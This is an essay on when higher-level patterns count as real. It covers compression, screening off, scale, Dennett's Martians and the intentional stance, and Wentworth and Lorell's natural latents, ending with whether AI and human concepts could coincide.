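They replace surprise with the length of the shortest program for the map Φ. Density and pressure have short formulae, but in their view a glider in the Game of Life can hardly be defined more briefly than by listing its cells. They call the second kind of map incompressible and accept that the difference is one of degree. But an incompressible map can still be short. A glider takes only sixteen forms, counting its four directions of travel, and each fits in a square of nine cells, so the whole list is 144 bits long. Whether a list this short compresses can depend on the choice of programming language.

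A bigger difficulty is that the equation is too easy to satisfy. A map that puts every state into one group satisfies it, and so does a map that records only the total energy of an isolated box, which never changes. Neither describes how the water moves. Carroll and Parola say that a real pattern lets people make fairly accurate predictions from very little data, which presumably excludes both maps, but they leave open how to quantify such patterns. Wallace faces the same problem, because he describes the fluid equations as among the "scientifically interesting facts" about the box, and someone has to judge what is interesting.

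### Viruses and trout-turkeys

Franklin and Robertson, in *Emerging into the Rainforest*, propose a stricter test. They want to admit the objects of every successful science without admitting arbitrary combinations of things. An entity passes if it takes part in a novel higher-level dependency that screens off lower-level detail.

Their example of screening off is a kettle. Let B be the fact that the water is at 100°C under ordinary conditions, A the fact that it boils, and L the exact motion of its molecules. Screening off requires that

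P(A | L) > P(A), and P(A | B and L) ≈ P(A | B).

The first part is that the molecules matter, since the kettle is more likely to boil if they move faster. The second is that they stop mattering once the temperature is known, since the kettle would still boil if two molecules had swapped places.

A dependency is novel if it is of a different type from the lower-level dependencies behind it. Two stars that orbit each other fail this part of the test. Astronomers can predict the pair's path around a black hole by tracking only the pair's centre of mass, but they use the same law of gravity that applies to each star alone. A gas passes, because the laws for its molecules work equally well backwards in time, while the equation for how the gas settles into equilibrium does not.

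The tobacco mosaic virus passes both parts of the test. It has 2,130 identical protein units arranged in a helix around a strand of RNA. The protein units and RNA affect whether a tobacco leaf becomes mottled, but a botanist who knows that the virus is active can predict the mottling without knowing more about them. The amino acids in the virus can't cause mottling on their own.

A trout-turkey is a supposed object made up of one trout and one turkey, wherever they are. It fails as a level of description because anyone predicting its average position has to follow both animals and recalculate the average each time. Total cholesterol also fails, because its effect on heart disease depends on how much of it is high-density or low-density. Neither failure depends on the observer's interests, since someone very interested in trout-turkeys would still have to follow both animals.

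The novelty requirement is more open to dispute. Carroll and Parola count the motion of the Earth's centre of mass around the Sun as a standard case of emergence, because it lets astronomers ignore nearly everything about the Earth's particles. Applying the reasoning about the two stars, Franklin and Robertson would say that this motion adds nothing new. They all accept the same facts about the orbit but disagree about which facts justify adding something to the list of what exists.

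The main objection to screening off concerns the sign ≈. Suppose the exact motion of the molecules fixes what will happen. Someone who knows it will then give A a probability of either 0 or 1. If the higher-level law gives A a probability of x, the two forecasts differ on average by

2x(1 − x).

The average difference is 0.002 for a law that holds 999 times in 1,000, but 0.42 for one that holds 70 per cent of the time, so in the second case the detail still matters a great deal. Franklin and Robertson allow x to take any value, but in such a world only very reliable laws could screen off the full detail. Even the reliable law gives a difference of 0.999 in the one case where it fails. The choice of distortion measure determines whether to judge a law by its average or its worst case.

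Franklin and Robertson offer two replies. Scientists can sometimes state the exceptions in advance, for instance by excluding the finely balanced arrangements of molecules that would stop a gas from settling down. The equality is then exact for the remaining cases. Otherwise the exceptions may be so rare that they hardly matter, as with gases, where they are a minute fraction of all possible arrangements. Both replies work well in statistical physics. For other sciences, Franklin and Robertson say each will have its own standard for a good approximation, which amounts to letting its practitioners set a noise tolerance. They accept some vagueness as unavoidable, because clouds and the particles of quantum field theory both have blurry edges.

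### Real at a scale

Ladyman and Ross hold that what exists is relative to scales of length and time, and Ladyman adds energy, the number of parts and the number of interactions. The best vacuum made on Earth contains more atoms per cubic centimetre than some of the gases that astronomers study, so whether a region contains a gas depends on how large a region one considers. A metal bar counts as rigid for the law of the lever only if the forces on it are small enough. Specifying the scale settles the answer, just as specifying a reference frame settles a passenger's speed. The scales are also systematically connected. Treating light as rays works as long as its wavelength is small compared with the objects in its path, and wave theory explains why it stops working when the objects are smaller than the wavelength.

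All this is compatible with the view that people decide which regions count as things. The philosopher Katherine Hawley sketches such a view in *Protecting rainforest realism*, by Stanford, Humphreys and colleagues (2010), a symposium on Ladyman and Ross's book. On her view, the basic facts concern which properties occur where. People find some regions interesting, often because they are thermodynamically stable, and call them things, but their interest reflects nothing fundamental beyond that stability. Ladyman and Ross come close to this view, at least about chairs. They reply in the same symposium that they expect metaphysics to explain only why some observers find it useful to pick chairs out, not the specific nature of chairs.

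Kyle Stanford raises a different objection in the symposium. Ladyman and Ross think theories can predict new phenomena because they describe real relationships. But the nineteenth-century anatomist J. F. Meckel used the theory that embryos pass through the adult forms of their ancestors to predict, correctly, that human embryos would have gill slits at some stage. Biologists have since abandoned that theory, so one good prediction is not enough to show that the pattern behind it is real.

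Ladyman's idea of triangulation gives some protection against such cases, because it requires a real object to be detectable through several kinds of measurement and at several scales. Geologists first proposed tectonic plates to explain rocks and fossils, and magnetic measurements of the ocean floor later led to the theory's acceptance. The physicist Jean Perrin estimated Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, from several unrelated phenomena. The agreement between his estimates convinced the mathematician Henri Poincaré that atoms were real. The estimates ranged from about 6 × 10^23 to 7.5 × 10^23, so people still had to decide how close was close enough. But if atoms weren't real, we would have no reason to expect the estimates to be anywhere near one another.

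Agreement between measurements is good evidence that something is there, but it doesn't show that the thing is a sensible unit. A spring balance and a pair of scales, for example, will give the same mass for a trout-turkey. Ladyman's demand therefore has to be combined with a test such as screening off.

### How much a gap between scales helps

All these accounts allow approximation, so someone still has to decide how much error to accept. One reply is that the decision makes little difference when the scales are far apart, and the box of water shows how well this can work. To give the water a density at each point, a physicist averages over a small cube around it. If the molecules were scattered independently, the number in a cube with an average of N would typically vary by about 1/√N of that average. A cubic centimetre of water contains about 3.3 × 10^22 molecules, which gives these sizes:

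| Variation accepted | Molecules needed | Side of the cube |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100 | 1.4 nanometres |
| 1% | 10,000 | 7 nanometres |
| 0.01% | 10^8 | 140 nanometres |
| 0.0001% | 10^12 | 3 micrometres |

Even if the tolerance were 100,000 times stricter, the cube would still be thousands of times narrower than the box. (Water resists compression, so its density varies even less than this.) Observers with very different tolerances will therefore use practically the same description of a slow current several millimetres wide. The levels often have widely separated timescales as well. Ladyman points out that molecules collide far faster than the pressure of a gas changes, and that the cells in a muscle fibre interact much faster than a running animal moves.

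But the gap between molecules and currents doesn't guarantee another gap at larger scales. A turbulent flow contains eddies of many sizes, and the small ones affect the large ones. A weather forecaster who averages the air over squares ten kilometres wide, or even one kilometre wide, loses eddies that influence the later weather. Neither average has exact equations of its own, so forecasters have to estimate the effect of the eddies they left out. They choose the size of the squares based on the accuracy they need and the computing power they have.

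Living things also often lack a clean gap between scales. Ladyman notes that biological processes at very different scales affect one another in ways that depend on their history, and that hormone specialists have to deal with both iodine and the thyroid gland. A change to one letter of DNA can alter a whole organism. Physics has exceptions too. Wallace mentions the cloud chamber, in which a single subatomic particle leaves a visible trail of vapour, so physicists have to describe particles and vapour together.

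In other cases the description fails gradually. A pendulum with a little friction swings almost regularly for a while, and how long someone can keep using the frictionless equation depends on how much error they will accept.

A gap between scales isn't always necessary, however. Carroll and Parola mention the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down. Physicists can replace each square block of these magnets with its average. At the temperature where the whole magnet is about to lose its overall direction, there are patches of aligned magnets of every size, so no gap separates the scales and no block size stands out. But the blocks then behave statistically much like the original magnets, so physicists get the same large-scale laws whichever block size they choose.

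Beliefs seem to have a gap for some predictions and not for others. Almost any account of a man's beliefs will predict that he ducks a flying brick, whatever his neurons are doing in detail. But Ella's beliefs and desires, as either Brown or Jones described them, didn't screen off the details of her last moments. Dennett thought those details would have favoured Brown's prediction.

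## What a far more capable observer would keep or discard

Brown and Jones ignored the details of Ella's last moments because they had no practical way to use them. An observer with enough computing power could use them, and might then have no need to talk about Ella's beliefs at all. This suggests an argument that higher-level patterns are real only for observers of limited power:

1. A higher-level pattern is real because describing things in terms of it saves computation.
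2. An observer with enough computing power has no need to save computation.
3. For such an observer, higher-level patterns are therefore not real.

If the argument works, gliders, gases and beliefs would drop off the list of what exists as observers got better at calculating.

### Nozick's Martians

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, answers an early version of this argument, which he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick imagined Martians so intelligent that people are to them what a simple thermostat is to a clever engineer. They see Wall Street as a vast crowd of particles and can predict, days ahead, the ink marks on the paper tape that records the closing Dow Jones average, without supposing that anyone believes or wants anything. So perhaps people are believers only for observers who share human limitations.

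Dennett's treatment of a lectern left him open to this objection. Anyone can predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett doesn't count the lectern as a believer because this supposition gives us no predictive power we didn't already have, whereas the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict people. But the Martians can predict people without it. Dennett answers that observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

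A better reason to exclude the lectern is that "it stays put" already describes everything it does, so adding beliefs and desires only makes the description longer. With people, beliefs and desires replace a great deal of other detail. We can draw this distinction without referring to any observer's limits.

Dennett then has the Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors. They predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he speaks. But countless other movements, even those of a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market. Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern. Dennett compares them to someone who doesn't understand an engine because they don't realise that various devices would work in its spark-plug sockets.

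Dennett adds a prediction contest. A person hears Mrs Gardner on the telephone, repeating the caller's news that he will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner, and asking him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The person predicts that a car carrying two people and a bottle will arrive within the hour. A Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating every event on the way, including the braking that prevents a collision at a junction five miles off. The Martian would find the person's success miraculous. An audience member in Oxford objected that the Martian could have calculated the person's prediction too. Dennett replied that the Martian would still be baffled that something so cut off from the relevant events had produced a true sentence about them.

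McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology* (section *Dennett and the Intentional Stance*), object that this bafflement has little to do with beliefs. They imagine a rock on a rugged slope with nothing to catch it. A person can see at a glance that it will reach the bottom, and so must cross a line painted halfway down. A Martian that can only calculate forwards moment by moment would find this prediction just as miraculous. The contest therefore shows that such a Martian misses some general facts, but not that those facts must be about minds.

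The stockbroker is a better example for Dennett. One broker may speak an order while another types it. Both are ordering 500 shares, but their movements may share no physical feature that sets them apart from everything else people do.

### Whether the reply still depends on compression

Suppose a million equally likely movements would all place the same order. Naming the order then takes about 20 fewer bits than naming the exact movement, so the pattern still passes Dennett's compression test. The Martians can do without the shorter description, but it exists because the movements all have the same effect on the market, and they would have that effect even if nobody wanted a shorter description.

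The argument from unlimited computation goes wrong because Dennett's test requires only that a shorter description exist, whether or not anyone needs it. Similarly, a sonata's score is still accurate when a pianist knows the piece by heart and doesn't need it.

The reply depends on what counts as the same effect. Two brokers who place the same order stir the air differently, and soon almost every molecule on the trading floor is in a different place. Dennett says the effects are "just about the same", which is true of orders and prices but not of particles. A Martian interested only in particles could correctly say that no two movements have the same effect. But if it asks which changes to the broker's behaviour would have changed the price, it has to group his movements by the order they place, however much computing power it has. Those groups don't follow physical similarity. Changing two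 consonants turns "five hundred" into "nine hundred", which is a different order, while a different broker with a different accent can place the same one.

The groups also have blurred boundaries. A Martian who knew the position of every particle might ask exactly how badly a broker can mumble before his words no longer count as an order. Knowing more about vocal cords wouldn't settle this. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy warned against such questions. He thought that belief and similar concepts are meaningful only within approximate theories, so it is unfair to reject them because nobody can define them for every possible state of the world.

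### The chess player in thirty seconds

In the Game of Life, people are now in something like the Martians' position. Treating the chess-playing configuration as a chess player saves computation, and Dennett called that saving "stupendous".

Suppose that finding White's next move cell by cell means following 10^13 cells, the size Poundstone estimated for a self-reproducing machine, through 300,000 ticks, roughly in line with Dennett's figures. If updating a cell takes ten operations, the total is

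10^13 × 10 × 300,000 = 3 × 10^19 operations.

The fastest computers of 1991 did roughly 10^10 operations a second and would have taken about 95 years to do this calculation. The fastest ones now do more than 10^18, so they would take about 30 seconds, ignoring the time spent moving data in and out of memory.

300,000 ticks is probably far too few. Turing machines since built in Life take around 10,000 ticks per computation step, so 300,000 ticks would allow about 30 steps, and no chess program can choose a move in 30 steps. A million steps would take about twelve days to calculate, which is feasible now but wasn't in 1991.

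The ratio between the numbers of operations the two methods need is a better measure of the chess player's reality than the time saved, because it doesn't depend on the speed of the machine. If a chess program needs 10^9 operations to choose a good move, calculating the cells takes 30 billion times as many, even now that faster computers have made that calculation practical. If reality depended on the time saved, then on Dennett's figures the chess player would be a hundred million times less real than it was in 1991, although its cells behave the same way.

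The calculation also gives the observer a grid of 10^13 cells rather than a chess move. To learn that White's rook has taken the queen, the observer has to know which stream of gliders stands for that move. Asking what White would have done if the black bishop had been one square to the left requires working out which cells to change. Even an observer with unlimited computing power therefore needs the chess description to ask or answer a question about chess.

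At 30 seconds a move, calculating a match of 10,000 games, each with 80 moves, would still take about nine months. Someone who knew that White was running a much stronger program could bet on White at once.

To predict a single move, though, a fast observer who knows the exact position does better by calculating the cells, because that also reveals whether stray debris is about to wreck the machine. Such an observer might stop using chess to make these predictions, even though the chess pattern is still in the data. Similarly, the neural networks that Finzi and colleagues gave more computation apparently stopped using the moving shapes in rule 54, which were also still in the data.

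### The brick

Dennett thought the savings were no greater in Life than in the actual world, where his example was a man who ducks when someone throws a brick at him. Computers have since become fast enough to simulate large Life patterns cell by cell, but not a man atom by atom. A man contains about 7 × 10^27 atoms, and molecular simulations typically advance in steps of about 10^−15 seconds. The table below assumes ten operations per item per step, which is far too few for atoms, because each one exerts forces on many others.

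| What the observer calculates | Items | Steps | Operations | Time at 10^18 a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One chess move in Life, on Dennett's figures | 10^13 cells | 300,000 | 3 × 10^19 | 30 seconds |
| Half a second of a man ducking | 7 × 10^27 atoms | 5 × 10^14 | 3.5 × 10^43 | about 10^18 years |
| The same half second in his brain | 10^15 synapses | 500 | 5 × 10^18 | 5 seconds |

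At the level of atoms, the calculation would take about 80 million times the age of the universe. A computer a billion times faster would still need a billion years.

The observer would also have to find out where the atoms are. In Life, as Dennett points out, nothing is hidden, so anyone can copy the starting position exactly. In air, a small error in one molecule's position grows roughly a hundredfold at each collision, and a molecule collides several billion times a second. A forecast of the exact positions therefore fails almost at once, while the forecast that the man will duck remains as reliable as before. In *True Believers*, Dennett says that patterns of belief and desire persist despite physical disturbances of this kind, which might as well be random.

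So even a very powerful observer needs to save computation unless its power is unlimited. It can treat the chess player as a grid of cells, but it still needs a description of the man that is much coarser than atoms. Saving computation would also help it with other work. If it used 3 × 10^19 operations on one chess move, it couldn't use them on a harder problem, so the savings would be useful as long as it had harder problems to solve.

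### Finer patterns in what people call noise

A more capable observer might keep our patterns and find more order in what they leave out, as Brown found order in what Jones treated as noise. In chess, a position in the middle of a game often has about 35 legal moves, of which Dennett thinks perhaps half a dozen have any merit. Picking out one of 35 equally likely moves takes 5.1 bits, and picking out one of six takes 2.6. Assuming that the player wants to win therefore provides about half the information needed to identify the move, and a more capable observer might find finer patterns that provide some of the rest.

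An observer who also knew the player's habits and how tired she was might fill in much of the rest, but it would still be assuming that she wants to win. Tiredness helps to predict a blunder because a tired player looks for a good move and misses it.

The same could be true of people in general. Dennett admits that the intentional stance can't predict exactly which shares a trader will buy or which words a politician will use. It does much better with slightly vaguer predictions, such as that the trader won't buy utilities today. It also works over long chains of events. If the US Secretary of State announced that he was a paid Soviet agent, anyone could predict that the President would consult the Cabinet, that the Cabinet would support suspending the Secretary, and that newspapers would print editorials and then readers' letters about them. A better observer could also predict the wording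 of the letters while keeping all of these predictions.

However, finer patterns don't always fit inside coarser ones. Streets fit inside districts if each street lies in only one district. If streets cross district boundaries, someone who knows only a house's street may not know its district. Similarly, each belief might correspond to a group of brain states in a finer account of the brain, or the brain states that best predict behaviour might cut across beliefs, so that two people with the "same" belief share little that affects what they do.

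### Churchland's forecast

Paul Churchland expected the second outcome. *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981) presents the everyday account of the mind as a radically false theory, which a completed neuroscience will displace instead of smoothly reducing. A smooth reduction would be like deriving the gas laws from the motion of molecules, which explains why the laws work and leaves them in use. Displacement would be more like biologists dropping the theory that embryos pass through the adult forms of their ancestors, along with the stages it described.

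According to Dennett, nobody appreciated the predictive power of talk about beliefs more than Churchland. He compared what a person says to a one-dimensional projection of a four- or five-dimensional solid in the brain. The comparison partly undermines his forecast, because a neuroscientist who knew the solid could calculate its projection and so recover the person's sentences, even if they were a poor guide to what produced them.

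Dennett accepts that neuroscience might find a better pattern, but he calls Churchland's forecast a hunch and offers to discuss odds with anyone who wants to bet on it. He agrees that a more detailed description will explain more of what people now treat as noise. A complete record of the brain would explain the most, but it would be so cumbersome that people might reasonably prefer a simpler scheme with more errors, just as they keep talking about tables and chairs when philosophers urge them to stop.

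This answer about computing effort is much weaker than it was in 1991. A human brain has perhaps 10^15 synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. On the crude figures in the table, a fast computer would take about five seconds to calculate half a second of their activity. The main obstacles now are that nobody can measure all these connections in a living person or knows whether ten operations per synapse would be enough. Both are gaps in knowledge that a more capable observer might fill.

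Pointing out that talk of beliefs saves computation also doesn't answer a claim about what exists. The saving explains why people will go on talking about beliefs, but an observer that could easily compute the detail wouldn't have that reason. Dennett's reply to Nozick is a better answer, because the broker's different movements would still place the same order however easy the detailed calculation became. Churchland would have to show that grouping people's behaviour by beliefs is a mistake even about which changes make a difference, and a more accurate forecast of the broker's vocal cords wouldn't show that.

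van der Burg and Eardley (2000), in *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat in his Closet?*, raise two other objections. They argue that Churchland relies on a hidden promise about what neuroscience will find. They also deny that the everyday account of the mind is an empirical theory, and only a theory can lose its place to a better one. Their second objection isn't open to Dennett in any simple form, since he defends talk of beliefs by its record of successful predictions.

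### An observer inside the world

Unlike the Martians in Nozick's story, who watch Wall Street as if from outside, a real observer is part of the world it predicts. Ismael (2019) argues in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that no such observer could predict everything, even if the laws of nature were deterministic.

She considers a box with a red light and a green light. If someone feeds it a prediction of green, it flashes red, and vice versa. The box is easy to build and needs no randomness. A predictor that has to feed the box its prediction will always be wrong if the box is working. More computing power doesn't help, because the prediction helps cause what the box does. The Martians would have a similar problem if they published their forecasts of the Dow, since traders would act on them.

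Ismael's explanation is that an observer inside the world can never know the world's total state. The past events it has recorded, however many, determine what happens next only if nothing else exists that could interfere, and no list of events includes that fact. Under relativity, the Martians could be certain of the Dow's closing figure three days ahead only if they knew the present state of everything within about 78 billion kilometres, the distance light travels in three days. Information from the edge of that region would not arrive until the market closed.

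Memory sets a limit too. Suppose an observer's memory holds m bits and the rest of the world has n bits of detail, with n larger than m. The rest of the world has 2^n possible states and the memory only 2^m, so at least one memory state has to stand for 2^(n−m) or more states of the world. With 40 bits of memory and 60 bits of surroundings, 2^(n−m) is about a million. The observer therefore has to coarse-grain, treating many detailed states as one.

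The counting argument shows that no small memory can represent every possible state of a larger world exactly, but the actual state might still have a short description. For example, someone who knows how a Life grid started can describe its late positions briefly. An observer that somehow had such a description of the world could store the world exactly. Ismael's argument bears on whether the observer could ever know that the description was complete.

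These limits also apply to an observer's knowledge of itself. A Martian can't keep a full record of its own particles and still have memory for anything else, so it needs a coarse description of itself. Dennett also claims that any beings who observe, theorise, predict and communicate must regard themselves as having beliefs and desires. He thinks the Martians might fail to see people that way, but must have the concepts of belief and desire. The limit on memory supports only part of this, because a coarse self-description needn't refer to beliefs.

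The size of an observer's memory limits how many groups it can represent, but doesn't determine where their boundaries go. Take the two-digit number that goes up by 7 at every tick. An observer that can distinguish only ten states could track the last digit, which is enough to predict its own next value, or the first digit, which isn't. It could also use any of about 6 × 10^85 other ways to sort the hundred numbers into ten equal groups. An observer with a billion times a person's memory would still have to leave things out, and if it had no interest in markets, it might not distinguish a broker ordering shares from one ordering lunch.

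## When two observers must share a concept

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes that a wide variety of minds will summarize the world in roughly the same way, and that people already use these summaries. He therefore thinks that two observers who both have to leave things out are unlikely to keep such different information that neither could understand the other.

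### Three claims in one

The natural abstraction hypothesis combines three claims:

- The world permits short summaries. Most of what happens inside a thing makes no difference far away, and what does make a difference fits into a few numbers.
- Different kinds of learner find the same summaries.
- Ordinary human concepts are among them.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. A sailor ten miles from a lighthouse needs to know the colour and timing of the flash but nothing about the atoms in the lamp, so a short summary exists. However, a creature without eyes might never form it. Two machines might also summarise ocean currents in the same way, one that no person has ever used.

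The first claim has the most support. In his slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth argues that science could hardly work as it does if short summaries weren't common. For the second claim, he and David Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the likely meanings before they hear the word. But babies and their parents have the same kind of brain, so this is weak evidence about other kinds of mind. Experiments on neural networks test the claim more directly.

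A reader's comment on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* distinguishes the claim that some abstractions are useful from the stronger claim that only one set is. Rival scientific schools are evidence against the stronger claim, because they describe the same phenomena in different terms. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's programme, distinguishes the hypothesis that minds converge on the same concepts from his mathematical account of what those concepts are. The mathematics could be right about which concepts translate from one mind to another even if few learners used those concepts.

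Early criticism of the mathematics included *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, whose author was unimpressed by the technical ideas. Wentworth admitted in reply that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite approximations. In *Natural Latents: The Math*, he and Lorell then introduced natural latents as a framework that handles approximation well.

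### Mediation and redundancy

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same data. The data come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, and both models give every possible observation the same probability. But each model explains the data with its own latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly. Alice's latent A is natural if it meets two conditions, each to within a permitted error, measured in bits.

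**Mediation:** I(X₁;X₂|A) ≤ ε_med. For someone who knows A, one part of the data contains almost no information about the other.

**Redundancy:** H(A|X₁) ≤ ε_red and H(A|X₂) ≤ ε_red. Someone who has seen either part alone has almost no uncertainty left about A.

Temperature is their standard example. Two well-separated regions of a gas in equilibrium give nearly the same estimate of its temperature, which is redundancy. Once someone knows the temperature, the molecules in one region reveal almost nothing more about the molecules in the other, which is mediation. (Mediation is a form of screening off, applied to two parts of the data.)

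Now suppose that Bob's latent B also mediates between the two parts, with error ε_med. Bob's latent then nearly determines Alice's:

H(A|B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

To see why, suppose someone knows B and then learns X₁. By redundancy, the uncertainty left about A is at most ε_red. The information X₁ gives about A is at most what it gives about X₂, which is at most ε_med by mediation, plus the uncertainty about A that remains given X₂, which is again at most ε_red. The uncertainty about A given B alone is therefore at most ε_med + 2ε_red.

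Alice can't get this guarantee with any other kind of mediating latent. Bob could use all of X₁ as his latent, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone and, by the same argument, from X₂ alone.

The guarantee holds in only one direction, so Bob's latent may contain much that Alice's lacks. Each latent determines the other only if both are natural. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls natural latents a first answer to whether an alien mind could have concepts that ours can't express. It also mentions another approach, Sam Eisenstat's condensation, which concerns how an agent's concepts arise from its predictions.

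### Five hundred tosses each

Suppose that two people each see 500 tosses of one coin, whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The two runs are X₁ and X₂. The chance of heads mediates between them exactly, because for someone who knows it, one run contains no information about the other. But neither person can recover it exactly. A run of 500 gives an estimate with a standard error, or typical mistake, of about

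√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.022.

The two estimates typically differ by √2 times as much, or 0.032. Whether the two people report the same number therefore depends on how they round it:

| Estimates rounded to the nearest | How often the two people agree |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 75% |
| 0.05 | 54% |
| 0.02 | 25% |
| 0.01 | 13% |

The two observers share the concept "chance of heads" only to within a few hundredths. A third decimal place would reflect one particular run of tosses more than the coin.

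Suppose Alice's latent is a coarser quantity, whether the first run has more heads than tails. It carries 1 bit of information, and someone who has seen only the second run is uncertain about it by 0.21 bits on average. Suppose Bob is a physicist who describes the coin by its shape and weight distribution. If that description fixes the chance of heads, it mediates exactly. By the theorem, someone who knows Bob's description then has at most 0.41 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, and the actual amount is about 0.15 bits.

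Bob may still have no concept of a coin that favours heads. The theorem implies that his measurements together nearly determine Alice's answer, but no single measurement has to correspond to it. Similarly, an AI's internal variables could jointly determine a human concept that the AI never uses as a unit.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a similar case with 1,000 tosses in each run and a chance of heads that could be anything from 0 to 1. The redundancy error is 0.058 bits and the bound is 0.12 bits. Their errors are smaller because the runs are longer and fewer of their coins are nearly fair. So the same concept can be more or less natural depending on the mix of coins.

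### The half bit that more data can't remove

Making the runs a hundred times as long would reduce the redundancy error for "more heads than tails" from 0.21 to about 0.02 bits. Longer runs don't help in the same way with the exact chance of heads, because specifying an exact number takes infinitely many digits, which makes the error infinite by the redundancy condition above.

Wentworth and Lorell's earlier posts used a looser condition, which requires only that the second part of the data add little about the latent once someone has seen the first. In a comment on *Stochastic natural latent implies deterministic natural latent*, a reader gives the example of a bathroom where the temperature affects both the mirror and a person's skin. Someone who sees that the mirror is foggy learns almost nothing more about the temperature from goose pimples, but still doesn't know the temperature. Temperature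 then meets the looser condition, while "cold enough to fog the mirror" meets the stricter one. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind exists with similar errors. Their proof had an invalid step, and a note added a year later announces a new proof.

Even under the looser condition, the exact chance of heads still has an error. The second run cuts the standard error from 0.022 to 0.016. This halves the variance, which adds ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit, of information about the coin. One run gives about 2.3 bits and both together give about 2.8. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) points out that this half bit remains however long the runs are, because a second run always doubles the sample. More data therefore makes a concept of fixed coarseness easier to share but never lets two people share the exact quantity.

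*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects the two conditions to older results in information theory. Peter Gács and János Körner asked how much two people can each work out from their own data and be certain that they agree. Aaron Wyner asked how simple a complete explanation of a correlation can be. The table applies both measures to a fair coin toss that one person sees directly and another sees through a noisy copy.

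| Chance that the copy is wrong | Certain to agree | Mutual information | Simplest full explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0 bits | 0.531 bits | 0.873 bits |

An exact natural latent exists only if all three quantities are equal, and even a little noise makes them differ. If a fresh toss replaces one copy in a hundred, the mutual information is still 0.955 bits, but the amount the two people are certain to agree on drops to zero. So natural latents can only be approximate in a noisy world.

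The errors also trade off against each other. Let m be the mediation error, and let r₁ and r₂ be what each part of the data adds about the latent for someone who has seen the other part. For any data and any latent,

r₁ + r₂ = I(A;X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) + m.

With the 10 per cent noisy copy, an explanation that accounts for all the agreement between the two parts has m = 0, so r₁ and r₂ add up to at least 0.873 − 0.531, or 0.342 bits. An observer can reduce r₁ and r₂ by leaving some of that agreement unexplained. For two nearly identical views of data that follow a bell curve, the best balance leaves an error of about a fifth of a bit on each condition.

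*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* concludes that when an AI and people share any concept, each side's version will contain a remainder that the other's lacks. How much this matters depends on the concept. A remainder of half a bit is a large part of the 2.8 bits about the coin, but would be a small part of a concept that carried hundreds of bits. The post admits that calculating remainders may not be useful in practice, and *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* concedes that the world isn't even approximately Gaussian (Gaussian data follow bell curves).

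### When predictions differ

The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it is much less tolerant of differences between the two agents' predictions. Wentworth and Lorell found a counterexample themselves and published it in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). Suppose someone sends a million random bits down a line. Alice is almost certain that the line works and the output will match the input. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and the output will be unrelated noise. Each gives the other possibility a probability of 2^−50, about one in a quadrillion.

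For Alice, the message is a natural latent because it appears at both ends of the line. For Bob, the two ends have nothing in common, so the natural latent is empty. Both latents have errors below a billionth of a bit, yet Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. The two agents' predictions are only about 50 bits apart by the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If Bob checked the first 50 bits of output and they all matched the input, he would think the line was about as likely to work as not. Ten more matches would make him about 99.9 per cent sure that it worked.

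Readers of the post doubted that this is a defect. One pointed out that a short scientific paper can rightly overturn a researcher's whole picture of the brain, so small amounts of evidence should be able to change concepts. Another suggested that a sensible agent would keep a separate set of concepts for each hypothesis instead of one set for the mixture. That works for Alice and Bob, who have each thought of both possibilities, but it works less well if an AI has a hypothesis that no person has considered.

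Wentworth and Lorell also offer a partial fix, in which each agent's latent is built by randomly redrawing each part of the data given the rest. In the example, the agents still disagree about how much their latents contain, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the data. Wentworth and Lorell prove a general bound for this method but call it mediocre because it gets worse as the number of parts grows.

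Equal predictions are the assumption most likely to fail between a person and a far more capable AI, since better prediction is much of what makes the AI more capable. The two only have to agree about the chosen X₁ and X₂. If both know only the counts of heads and tails, they can give the same odds on the next run of coin tosses, but not if the AI films each toss at high speed and calculates how the coin will land. A reader of the forum version of *Natural Latents* suggested that, if the theorem survives approximate agreement, a superintelligence would need concepts that map onto ours wherever it didn't predict much better than we do. Wentworth replied that the theorem doesn't always survive approximate agreement, though a version based on program lengths instead of probabilities does.

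Wentworth and Lorell start from Quine's problem that different models can make identical predictions, so their guarantee doesn't cover Brown and Jones, who make different predictions about Ella.

### Which parts, and whose goals

Alice and Bob must also divide the data in the same way. Suppose Bob treats every toss of the coin as a separate part. If one toss comes up heads, the chance that the coin favours heads rises only from 50 to 60 per cent, which leaves 0.97 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. Bob therefore cannot come close to recovering "favours heads" from each toss alone, although he nearly can from each run of 500. For this reason, Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into a few large parts, and they assume that the agents can agree on how to do so. A person can probably arrange this with an AI by asking it about parts the person has chosen, but it is harder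 to establish whether the AI would divide the world that way for its own purposes.

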